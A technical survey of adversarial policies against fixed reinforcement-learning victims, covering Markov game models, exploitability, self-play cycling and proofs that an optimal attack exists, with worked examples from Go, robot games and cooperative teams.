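# Adversarial Policies Against Fixed Victim Agents: When an Optimal Attack Exists and How Attacks Are Learned

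## Games, fixed victims and what an attack is

An adversarial policy is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained to make one particular agent fail. The attacker acts in the environment the two share, playing against the agent or alongside it in whatever way harms it most, and leaves its software unchanged. The subject draws on game theory, the study of how agents with separate goals behave, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Its starting point is that an agent whose behaviour has stopped changing is, to everyone else, part of the environment. Finding the attack that harms it most is then an ordinary optimisation problem with a single decision maker.

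In the game You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face in a physics simulator. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner never gets there. The game comes from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), where the two robots learned together. The blocker learned to raise a hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained a new blocker against a runner that was no longer learning. They rewarded the blocker only for the runner's failure, and it learned to win without ever standing up.

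The runner here is the *victim*. The *attacker* is whoever controls the blocker and wants the runner to do badly. A victim can also be a whole team.

### Four ways to write down a decision problem

A *reward* is a number that an agent receives after a step. The new blocker's reward was sparse. It received nothing until the end of an episode (one play of the game from start to finish), then a positive number for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.35. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards, and a good policy has a high expected return.

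The simplest model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has one agent and a state that the agent can observe in full. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) writes it as (S, A, T, R, γ, b₀). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward function, γ is the discount factor, and b₀ is a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future.

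Garrido-Merchán's running example is a corridor with three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Heading right from the middle cell has value V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because after a failed step the agent is still in the middle cell and its future reward is discounted by one step. This gives V ≈ 0.976. The value from the left-hand cell is about 0.857.

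Often the agent cannot observe the state. A *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, adds a set of observations O and a rule Z that gives the probability of each observation, so the full tuple is (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, b₀). Suppose an agent has to fetch an object from one of two rooms, and its sensor points to the correct room 85% of the time. If both rooms start out equally likely, one reading of "left" makes the left room 85% likely, and a second "left" raises that to 97%. Because earlier readings matter as well as the latest one, a policy for a POMDP uses the *history*, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode.

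With several decision makers who may have different goals, the model becomes a *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. It is a tuple (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀), where N is the set of agents, each agent i has its own action set Aᵢ and reward function Rᵢ, and the transition rule T depends on all the agents' actions at once. You Shall Not Pass is an example, since the two robots' next positions depend on how both of them move.

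Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined the fourth model for teams whose members cannot always talk, such as two robots pushing a box. In a *decentralised POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP, all agents share one reward and each acts on its own observations: (N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, Z, R, γ, b₀). (Bernstein and colleagues themselves fix a number of steps and leave out the discount.)

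An example from Garrido-Merchán shows why this is harder than it looks. Two rescuers must each enter one of two doors, and an injured person lies behind one of them. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both pick the correct door, −10 if both pick the wrong one, and a penalty if they pick different doors. With a penalty of 2, each should follow its own signal, and the pair scores 5.36 on average. With a penalty of 20, they do best to ignore their signals and agree on a door beforehand, which scores 0 on average. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but the larger penalty makes it riskier to act on information that one's partner lacks.

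Once the victim's policy is fixed, a lone attacker who observes everything relevant, including any memory the victim carries, faces an MDP. If some of that is hidden, the problem is a POMDP. Several attackers who share a reward and cannot see one another's observations face a Dec-POMDP. An optimal attack provably exists under conditions set out in the next section.

### Best responses and exploitability

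A two-player game is *zero-sum* when whatever one player gains, the other loses. A *best response* to fixed opponents is a policy that no other policy outperforms against them, and an *optimal attack* is a best response to the victim. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to throw each sign a third of the time. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same average reward, the *value* of the game, and a player with an equilibrium policy gets at least that value on average against any opponent.

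*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee: how much more a best response earns against it than the value of the game. Someone who always throws rock loses 1 per round to paper, the worst result possible. Someone who throws rock half the time and the other two signs a quarter each loses 0.25 per round, also to paper. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, average the figure over the two seats at the table. For a pair of policies π₁ and π₂, with J the first player's expected return, they define

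expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ],

where the maximum runs over all first-player policies π₁′ and the minimum over all second-player policies π₂′. At zero, the pair is an equilibrium.

A good record against familiar opponents is very weak evidence about this number. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which two players alternate forever between two small contests, with γ = 0.9. In the first, each shows one side of a coin, and player one wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In the second, player one's first option gives it 0 or 3 and its second gives it 2 or −1, depending on whether player two picks the first or second option. Player one chooses its first option 80% of the time in both contests, and player two chooses its first option 25% of the time. Starting from the coin contest, player one gets a return of 6.71, which is above the game's value of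 4.74.

Garrido-Merchán does not give the worst case, but it can be calculated with a little more arithmetic. A best-responding player two always shows the second side of the coin, which makes player one lose 0.6 per round on average, and always takes its first option in the other contest, which limits player one to 0.4. Player one's return falls to −1.26, which is 6 below the value, even though the policy had appeared to do better than the value.

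Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that any attack that earns more than the value of the game gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Only a best response gives the exact figure. The concept also depends on the game being zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues note that in a collaborative setting such as driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable, because a driver who does everything right still relies on others not to swerve. For a team with a corrupted member, the more natural measure is how far the team's reward drops.

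### Why the victim stays fixed

Assuming a fixed victim simplifies the mathematics, which is a reason to question the assumption. Gleave and colleagues defend it on practical grounds. Developers commonly train a model once and deploy it with unchanging weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). In safety-critical systems, engineers validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. However, freezing the model also lets an attacker practise for as long as they like against a target that cannot adapt.

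To practise, the attacker needs some access to the victim. With *black-box access*, the attacker can play against the victim and watch what it does, but cannot see its weights or internal activations. Wang and colleagues assume slightly more, which they call *gray-box access*. Their attacker can also run the victim's network on any input, but still cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source Go program has at least this level of access.

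A victim is "fixed" if it follows an unchanging rule that maps histories to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The rule can be complicated. In three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues studied, the victims were LSTMs, networks that carry an internal memory from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues' victim, the Go program KataGo, searches through possible continuations before each move, up to ten million in the hardest tests. Both count as fixed because the same history always gives the same action probabilities.

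A victim that updates its weights between episodes is not fixed. The same moves may have different odds of success after an update, so what the attacker learned earlier may be out of date. Garrido-Merchán describes the result as a decision problem whose transition probabilities and rewards change over time, which removes the usual guarantee that learning converges. Treating the victim's changing parameters as a hidden part of the state can sometimes make the problem stationary again, but the attacker then has to reason about the victim's whole course of training, a far larger problem than one game.

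### Three channels of attack

Acting as an opponent requires the least privilege, because the attacker only takes actions open to any player. Those actions can still affect what the victim observes, within limits. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who can change what a self-driving car's camera records by choosing where to walk, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. Similarly, a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data, but cannot alter anyone else's orders.

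Taking over a teammate means controlling a member of a cooperative team and using it to make the rest fail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the attacker must first plant an agent in the group or hack one already there. It also points out that a team may fail simply because it has lost a useful member, and in its experiments, making one agent act at random sharply raised the failure rate. A takeover attack is therefore evidence of manipulation only if it does more harm than a teammate acting at random.

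The remaining channel is perception, where the attacker alters the data that reach the victim's policy, usually by amounts too small to look suspicious. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such changes to what cooperating agents observe. An attack through perception is not an adversarial policy, because it does not require anyone to act in the environment.

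Researchers disagree about which channel requires a more powerful attacker. Gleave and colleagues say that a real attacker usually lacks direct access to another agent's observations. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats control of an agent as a stronger intervention than bounded changes to sensor data. Both can be right, because attackers have different kinds of access. A stranger on the pavement has no access to a car's camera feed, but someone who has broken into a robot team's network might find it easier to corrupt a sensor reading than to steer a robot. Some attacks assume too much power to be interesting. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of a method that adds two badly chosen moves to a Go board, because anyone able to force an opponent's moves could just make it resign.

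### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent plays many episodes, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. The algorithm does not need to be given the transition rule. A planner who knows that steps in the corridor succeed 80% of the time can solve for V on paper, whereas a learner has to take steps and learn from the outcomes. An attacker with black-box access also has to learn this way, even if it knows the rules of the game perfectly, because the transition rule now includes the victim's policy, which it cannot see. The result is a *learned attack*, which may be much weaker than an optimal one, so a failed attempt does not show that the victim is safe.

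*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* as reinforcement learning in which agents interact with copies or past versions of themselves. KataGo learned this way, and the runner learned against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. One might expect self-play to produce robust agents, since each new version is rewarded for exploiting the weaknesses of the last. Idealised forms of self-play have been proved to converge to an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit.

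Real training runs may not get there. If two copies of an agent play rock-paper-scissors and each new version is a best response to the previous one, the policy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, an example used in *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025). Every version beats its predecessor in every game, so a chart of wins against the previous version would show perfect progress, even though every version is as exploitable as a policy can be. The cause is *non-transitivity*, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. *DiffFP* (2025) adds that even in games without such loops, progress can stall because training reaches a local optimum or because the network cannot represent a good enough policy.

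Gentler updates don't remove the problem. Garrido-Merchán ran a rule called multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have scored well, on the same game. One player threw rock 40% of the time at the start and 14% of the time after two thousand steps, by which point the pair of policies was much further from the equilibrium than when it began. The average of all the policies along the way does approach the equilibrium, but developers who deploy the final policy instead don't benefit from this.

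How often cycling spoils self-play in practice is unsettled, but recent evidence suggests that self-play works better than its reputation implies. Rudolph and colleagues compared algorithms over 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information. Methods based on game theory and designed to avoid cycling did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient self-play when the latter was well tuned, which usually means pushing it more strongly towards random play than is common in single-agent work. They could establish this because their games, with millions of distinct situations for a player, are small enough for a computer to find the exact best response in under two minutes. The same check is infeasible in Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible states.

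## Proof that a best attack exists against a fixed victim

Nobody can compute the best response to a strong Go program, but one can still prove that a best response exists. A proof is needed because every possible attack on a victim could have a slightly better one above it, just as every number in the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ... has a larger one after it. There would then be no most harmful attack.

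### Folding the victim into the environment

The rock-paper-scissors player from the earlier example throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, paper earns 0.25 per round on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. An attacker who knows these three numbers can ignore the other player and treat the game as a choice among three actions with fixed average rewards.

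In a Markov game the victim's action also influences the next state, so the averaging has to cover transitions as well as rewards. Write a for the attacker's action, v for the victim's, and π(v | s) for the probability that the victim chooses v in state s. The attacker's own decision problem then has

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_v π(v | s) T(s′ | s, a, v)

R′(s, a) = Σ_v π(v | s) R(s, a, v),

where R is the attacker's reward. With several victims, v stands for the whole list of their actions, and π(v | s) is the product of their separate probabilities if they randomise independently.

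The averaging does not change any attack's expected return. In a given state, a given attacker action leads to each next state with the same probability in the game and in the new problem, and it earns the same expected reward. By induction over time steps, any attack policy therefore reaches each state at each time with the same probability in both. Its expected return is the discounted sum of its expected rewards, so it is also the same in both, and the two problems have the same best attacks.

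Gleave and colleagues use this reduction for their simulated robots. In their version, the environment samples the victim's action from the victim's policy, then moves to the next state. Their reward can also depend on the next state, which is evidence about what the victim did, so the average has to run over victim actions and next states together.

An attacker who observes the full state now has an MDP. The best achievable value from each state satisfies

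V(s) = max_a [ R′(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T′(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

This equation has exactly one bounded solution when γ is below 1. If two guesses at V differ by at most 10 in any state, putting both into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most 10γ, or 9 when γ = 0.9. Repeating the step drives all guesses towards the same answer. The survey *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021) summarises Denardo's general form of this contraction argument. With finitely many actions, some action attains the maximum in each state, and always taking such an action is an optimal attack.

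Hiding information from the attacker restricts only which policies the attacker can use and doesn't change the victim's policy. The same averaging therefore gives a POMDP when there is one attacker and a Dec-POMDP when there are several.

### The published proof for teams

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for cooperative teams in which any member may be broken or hostile. Defending against the worst case presupposes that a worst case exists, and Proposition 2.1 states that any such team with fixed policies has a most harmful attacker. The short proof sketch uses the same reduction.

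In the appendix, Li and colleagues give each agent i a type θⁱ, which is 1 if the attacker controls the agent and 0 if not, and they split the proof by the number of 1s. If the attacker controls no agents, every attack policy has the same effect, so all of them are optimal. If it controls one, the problem is a POMDP, and they cite Åström's 1965 work for the existence of an optimal policy. If it controls more than one, the problem is a Dec-POMDP, and they cite the 2002 version of the complexity paper by Bernstein and colleagues. In the main text, they assume one hostile agent per episode and call larger numbers a straightforward extension.

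Åström (1965) proved a result close to what the one-attacker case needs in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. According to *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, the process runs for N stages, the available controls form a compact set (for a set of numbers, closed and bounded), and the costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the control. A finite set of actions meets both conditions automatically. Working backwards from the last stage, Åström chooses the control that minimises the expected remaining cost at each point, and shows that the resulting rule is optimal among all rules that may use the full record of observations.

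The best control depends on the record only through the *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given everything seen and done so far. The problem with hidden information is therefore equivalent to one with full information whose states are beliefs, a result that *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) also credits to Åström.

However, N is finite in that proof, while Li and colleagues define the return as an infinite discounted sum. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) recounts that Smallwood and Sondik analysed finite POMDPs over a finite horizon in 1973. Sondik then extended the analysis to discounted costs in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). *Near Optimality of Quantized Policies in Stochastic Control Under Weak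 Continuity Conditions* (2014) states that a discounted POMDP reduces to an MDP over beliefs, and that an optimal policy for the MDP is optimal for the POMDP. With finitely many actions, the contraction argument shows that such a policy exists, so the one-attacker case needs a different citation but no new mathematics.

The citation for several attackers is a worse fit. The 2002 paper by Bernstein and colleagues concerns how hard it is to decide whether a team can reach a given reward. It contains no theorem that an optimal policy exists, and it considers undiscounted rewards over a finite horizon shorter than the number of states. Existence follows from this set-up because a team has finitely many deterministic policies over a finite horizon. The paper relies on this when a hypothetical machine guesses a joint policy and writes it down. A better reference would have been *Optimal and Approximate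 Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), which proves that an optimal deterministic joint policy exists for a finite horizon, though it does not treat the discounted infinite horizon either. Li and colleagues cite that work elsewhere in their paper, for the determinism of optimal cooperative policies.

The proposition is also worded too broadly. It covers "any" team with fixed policies and puts no conditions on the action and observation sets. The existence claim needs a condition such as finiteness, which Li and colleagues assume in their next proposition, about equilibria.

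### Victims that remember

Li and colleagues make a more basic slip in the appendix, where they write the attacker's transition rule as a function of the current state and the attacker's action. The formula for that rule contains the victims' policies, πⁱ(· | Hⁱ), which depend on the histories Hⁱ. The next state can therefore have different probabilities at two moments in an episode with the same state and attacker action, because the victims remember different things. A function of only the state and the attacker's action cannot represent this difference, so the attacker's problem as written is not a POMDP.

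Gleave and colleagues' paper has the same mismatch. They write the victim's policy as a function of the state, although most of their victims are LSTMs, which have memory.

A toy game shows how much reward an attacker can lose through this mistake. In every round, the attacker and the victim each show heads or tails, and the attacker scores 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. The victim tosses a fair coin for its first move and then copies the attacker's previous move. The rules carry nothing over from one round to the next, so the game by itself has a single state. In that state, showing heads has no definite value, because it earns 1 if the attacker showed tails last time and 0 if the attacker showed heads. Someone who tried moves at random and averaged the results would find that both moves are worth 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the discounted number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so they would conclude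 that every policy earns 5 in total.

An attacker can earn at most 5 with a policy for the one-state problem. Such a policy is a single probability p of showing heads, which stays the same in every round. From the second round on, the attacker scores when its move differs from its previous move, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so the return is at most 0.5 × 10 = 5.

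An attacker who simply alternates earns 0.5 on average in the first round and 1 in every round after it. The return is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, which comes to 9.5. No attack can do better, because no move beats a coin toss more than half the time and no round pays more than 1. Leaving out the victim's memory has hidden almost half of the damage that an attacker can do. (The attacker could also alternate by counting rounds, without a thought for the victim's memory, but the one-state model has no place for a counter either.)

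Adding the missing memory to the state repairs the model. Here that memory is the attacker's last move, so the state has three values: none yet, heads and tails. After the first round, the best action is always the opposite of the last move, and its value satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. From the start, the attacker gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. The transition rule is now a function of state and action, and solving the MDP gives the right answer.

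The attacker knows its own last move, so in this game the repaired problem is fully observable. Usually, though, the attacker cannot see the victim's memory. Suppose the victim reads the attacker's move through a sensor that errs 20% of the time, and the attacker cannot see the reading. The attacker then faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the victim's last reading. Alternating is still best, but it succeeds with probability 0.8 in each round after the first, so the expected return falls to 0.5 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.7.

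### Planning against fixed teammates

Researchers on cooperative planning had worked out this repair two decades before it mattered for attacks. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) presents an algorithm, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), for finding good policies for teams whose members cannot share what they see. JESP fixes the policies of all agents but one, finds the best policy for that agent, and moves on to the next agent until no change raises the team's reward. Each step computes a best response to fixed partners, and finding an attack on a team is the same calculation with the sign of the reward reversed.

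The agent whose turn it is faces what Nair and colleagues call "a complex but normal single-agent POMDP". They point out that the agent needs a belief about more than the state of the world, because it also has to predict what its teammates will do, which depends on what they have observed. So the state of its POMDP consists of the state of the world and the observation histories of all the other agents.

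Their test problem can be turned into an attack. Two agents stand in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other, each equally likely. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of its teammate. The team gets 20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. Suppose that both have listened once. The victim's fixed policy is to open the door away from the sound it heard. The other agent is hostile and heard the tiger on the left. For this attacker, the four possible combinations are:

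| Tiger | Victim heard | Probability | Victim opens | Team's reward if the attacker opens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.7225 | right | −100 |
| left | right | 0.1275 | left | −50 |
| right | left | 0.0225 | right | −100 |
| right | right | 0.1275 | left | +20 |

Opening the left door gives the team an average reward of −78.3, compared with −12.2 for opening the right door and −7.5 for listening again (when only one agent opens a door, the reward is 9 or −101). Opening the left door, where the tiger probably is, does the most harm because the victim will probably open the right door. An attacker who knew only that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 could not have worked this out, since the rewards depend on which door the victim opens.

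Nair and colleagues could leave the teammates' own past actions out of the state because those teammates were deterministic. Someone who knows a deterministic policy and the observations fed into it can reconstruct every action it took. A victim that randomises may base later choices on how its earlier coin tosses came out, so its history has to include its actions too. Let h be the victim's full history and o its next observation, which has probability Z(o | a, v, s′). The repaired transition rule is

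P(s′, h′ | s, h, a) = π(v | h) T(s′ | s, a, v) Z(o | a, v, s′),

where h′ is h with v and o added at the end. The rule needs no sum over v, because h′ itself records which action the victim took. Every term on the right depends only on the current pair (s, h), the attacker's action and the next pair, so the process is Markov. Anything else that lasts through the episode and affects the victim can go into the state in the same way, such as which of several versions of a program the attacker happens to be playing.

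However, the state space then grows with time. After 20 steps with four possible observations each, a victim has about 1.1 trillion possible observation histories, and with no final step the state space is infinite. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by describing each fixed agent as a *finite-state controller*, a machine with a finite number of memory settings, called nodes. One rule picks an action in each node, and another picks the next node after each observation. The copycat is a controller with three nodes: toss a coin, show heads, and show tails.

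The planner's state then consists of the state of the world, the current node of every fixed agent, and the planner's latest observation. A world with 100 states, two victims with five nodes each and four possible observations gives 100 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 states, however long the episode lasts. The planner's and victims' observations may be correlated, and both may depend on the actions just taken. Storing the planner's latest observation in the state makes that observation a fixed function of the state, which keeps the problem within the standard definition of a POMDP.

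An LSTM on a digital computer also has finitely many memory settings, since each number in its memory has a limited number of digits, so it is in principle a finite-state controller. It has far too many nodes to list, however. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (2023) partly avoids this difficulty by sampling from a simulator instead of writing out all the transitions, though it still uses the other agents' controllers. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) builds on the same extended state, so the repair is used in working algorithms as well as in proofs.

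### A proof that covers every case

The existence of a best attack has a simpler proof that does not refer to the transition rule. Suppose that there are finitely many attackers, each with finitely many actions and possible observations, and that the victims follow a fixed rule that maps histories to action probabilities. Suppose also that every reward has absolute value at most some number M, and that either the episode ends after a fixed number of steps or the discount factor γ is below 1. Then some deterministic attack earns at least as much as every other attack.

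Take the finite horizon first. A deterministic attacker needs an action for each sequence of observations it might have received. It does not need to look up its own past actions, because it can infer them from its policy. With two possible observations and four steps, there is one possible sequence before the first action, then two, four and eight, which makes 15 situations. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) pictures such a policy as a tree that branches with each observation. With two actions available in each situation, there are 2^15 = 32,768 policies. In general, an attacker with A actions, O observations (at least two) and n steps has

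A^((Oⁿ − 1)/(O − 1))

policies. Two attackers of this size have 2^30 joint policies, which is about a billion. The number is large but finite, each policy has a definite expected return against the fixed victims, and any finite list of numbers has a largest member.

The counting argument fails when the episode has no last step, because there are then infinitely many situations and deterministic policies, even with two actions and two observations. Discounting helps here because rewards far in the future contribute little to the return.

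Compare two attack policies that make the same choices for the first n steps. Their expected rewards over those steps are identical. After that, the rewards can differ by at most 2M per step, so the returns can differ by at most

2M(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = 2γⁿM/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and M = 1, two policies that agree for 73 steps have returns within 0.01 of each other, whatever they do afterwards.

Let V* be the smallest number that no deterministic attack's return exceeds. Some sequence of attacks has returns that get closer and closer to V*, and we need to find one attack that reaches it. At the first step there are only finitely many ways to act, so infinitely many attacks in the sequence make the same choice there. We keep those and discard the rest. At the second step there are only finitely many ways to respond to the possible observations, so infinitely many of the remaining attacks agree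 there too. We keep those and continue in the same way for every later step.

The remaining choices define a single attack, π*. For every n, π* agrees for n steps with infinitely many attacks from the original sequence, including some with returns arbitrarily close to V*. Its return is therefore at least V* − 2γⁿM/(1 − γ). This holds for every n, and the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the return of π* is exactly V*. The argument relies on the set of policies being *compact*, which means that any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. The bound of 2γⁿM/(1 − γ) makes the return a continuous function of the policy, and a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum.

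The proof works unchanged for several attackers, because a joint policy consists of one policy per attacker and the group still has only finitely many ways to act over the first n steps. It also covers an attacker who first chooses which agents to take over, as Li and colleagues allow. A team of N agents has 2^N subsets, each subset has a best attack, and the best of these attacks is the best overall.

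The proof works even if the victim has unlimited memory and the world has infinitely many states. It requires only that every attack has a definite expected return and that the attackers have finitely many choices at each step. Proposition 2.1 is therefore true under these conditions, despite the error about histories. The error matters only when someone uses the incomplete state to compute the attack, as in the copycat game, where it lowers the return from 9.5 to 5.

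The bound also implies that an attacker who finds the best policy for the first n steps and acts arbitrarily afterwards is within 2γⁿM/(1 − γ) of the optimum. A long enough finite problem therefore approximates the infinite one as closely as desired. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an algorithm with a similar guarantee for infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs, which gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time.

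Robots have continuous ranges of actions, so the finite assumption excludes them. Control theorists have extended the result to compact action sets by adding continuity conditions, without which a best attack may not exist. *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies* (2017) proves that optimal policies exist for teams with compact action sets, given further assumptions on costs and observations. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) shows that, for teams whose problem has a suitable static form, the cost need only be continuous in the actions, not in the observations.

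### Why the attacker need not randomise

The proof compared only deterministic attacks, so it leaves open whether an attacker could do better by randomising. In rock-paper-scissors between two adaptive players, a player who doesn't randomise loses because the opponent notices the pattern and exploits it. A fixed victim can respond to a pattern only in ways its rule already provides for.

Suppose that an attack randomises at one history, playing left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. Its return is 0.3 times the return of an otherwise identical attack that always plays left there, plus 0.7 times the return of one that always plays right. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of its two values, so the attacker can always play the better action there without lowering the return. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) repeats this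 step at every history where the policy randomises, in a proof that must also respect limits on cost.

With infinitely many histories, it is easier to remove all the coin tosses at once. Suppose the attacker tosses one coin for each possible history before the episode begins and records the results. Once the results are fixed, its policy is deterministic. The randomised attack is therefore equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at random, and its expected return is an average of the returns of deterministic policies. None of those returns exceeds V*, so the average cannot exceed V* either.

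The argument also works for several attackers, even if they share the results of their coin tosses. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) gives the corresponding theorem for control problems. Any team policy whose members randomise independently has a deterministic replacement that performs at least as well.

This result does not cover two cases. If the victims choose their policy at the same time as the attacker, the solution is an equilibrium, and Li and colleagues note that an equilibrium in deterministic policies may not exist. An attacker that cannot remember its history may also need randomness. In the copycat game, such an attacker earns 0.5 in total if it always shows heads and 5 if it tosses a coin each round. The averaging step fails here because the attacker must use the same probability p in every round, so its score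 per round, 2p(1 − p), is a curve that peaks at p = 1/2 instead of a straight line between the two deterministic choices.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves the more precise result that a memoryless policy may need to randomise when several states produce the same observation, but never after an observation that can come from only one state. In the copycat game, the hidden states are "the victim will show heads" and "the victim will show tails", and a memoryless attacker cannot tell them apart.

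### Attackers who cannot talk to each other

Treating a group of attackers as one attacker who controls them all can overstate the damage they can do. Suppose a victim guards one of two doors, chosen by a fair coin toss. One attacker sees which door is guarded but cannot enter. A second attacker must choose a door without seeing anything, and the pair scores 1 if that door is unguarded. Both act once, at the same time.

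The second attacker has two deterministic policies, left and right, and each succeeds half the time. The first attacker can't pass information to the second in time, so the best attack has value 0.5. If the two could pool their information, the second would always choose the open door and the value would be 1. An optimal attack exists in both cases, but pooling doubles its value. In general, the optimal value with pooled information is an upper bound for separate attackers, because attackers who pool information can still use any policies available to them separately.

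The gap closes if the first attacker moves one step earlier and the second can see where it stands. The two can agree beforehand that the first will stand by the open door, and the second then succeeds every time. The first attacker's position harms no one by itself and is useful only as a signal. The best attack for a group can therefore include moves that look pointless when one studies each attacker alone. Bernstein and colleagues argue more generally that decentralised planning problems cannot easily be reduced to centralised ones.

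Which model applies depends on whether the attacker can communicate with the hostile agents during the attack. Li and colleagues assume a single attacker, yet they give each hostile agent a policy that uses only its own history. This fits an attacker who installs malicious software on several robots and then loses contact with them. An attacker who steers all the robots over a live radio link can pool their observations, and therefore faces a POMDP with one combined set of observations and actions.

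Separate attackers may also miss the optimum if they improve their policies one at a time. Suppose that two attackers each press button A or button B, and score 1 if both press A, 2 if both press B and 0 otherwise. If both currently press A, each is already playing a best response to the victim and its partner, so a JESP-style search stops at 1, half the best possible score. The version by You and colleagues also finds only local optima, as they acknowledge, and they restart it from random policies to look for better ones.

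## When no best attack exists, and how hard one is to compute

The existence proof assumed finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards, and either a last step or a discount factor below 1. Without a last step or discounting, an attacker may have no best attack, even in a tiny game.

### A hiding game with no best attack

A victim hides on the left or on the right with equal probability and stays there. The attacker may look as often as it likes without penalty, and each look independently points to the correct side with probability 0.8. The attacker may strike one side at any time, which ends the game. It scores 1 if it strikes the victim's side and 0 if it strikes the other side or never strikes.

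A look that points left multiplies the odds in favour of left by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a look that points right divides them by 4. So the attacker only needs to track the lead, which is how many more looks have pointed to one side than to the other. With a lead of n, the odds are 4ⁿ to 1 and a strike at the leading side succeeds with probability 4ⁿ/(1 + 4ⁿ), which is 0.8 for a lead of one, 0.941 for two and 0.985 for three. An attacker who keeps looking eventually reaches any lead with probability 1. A lead of five takes 8.3 looks on average and gives a success probability of 0.999.

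Waiting for a lead of n + 1 is always more likely to succeed than waiting for a lead of n. But no attack succeeds with certainty, because every strike comes after finitely many looks, when the victim still has some chance of being on the other side. The success probabilities have a *supremum* of 1 (the smallest number that none of them exceeds), which no attack attains.

The compactness proof fails here because the return is no longer a continuous function of the policy. As n grows, the returns of the attacks "wait for a lead of n" approach 1, but the attacks converge to one that looks forever and scores 0. This discontinuity cannot occur when returns are discounted.

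Suppose that each look multiplies the eventual reward by 0.9. (A 10% chance at each look that the victim escapes for good would have the same effect.) Striking at once earns 0.5, and striking after one look earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A second look agrees with the first with probability 0.68, which raises the chance of success to 16/17. If the two looks disagree, they leave a tie, from which the attacker can earn 0.72. After the first look, looking again is worth 0.9 × (0.68 × 16/17 + 0.32 × 0.72) = 0.783, while striking immediately is worth 0.8, so the best attack is to look once and then strike.

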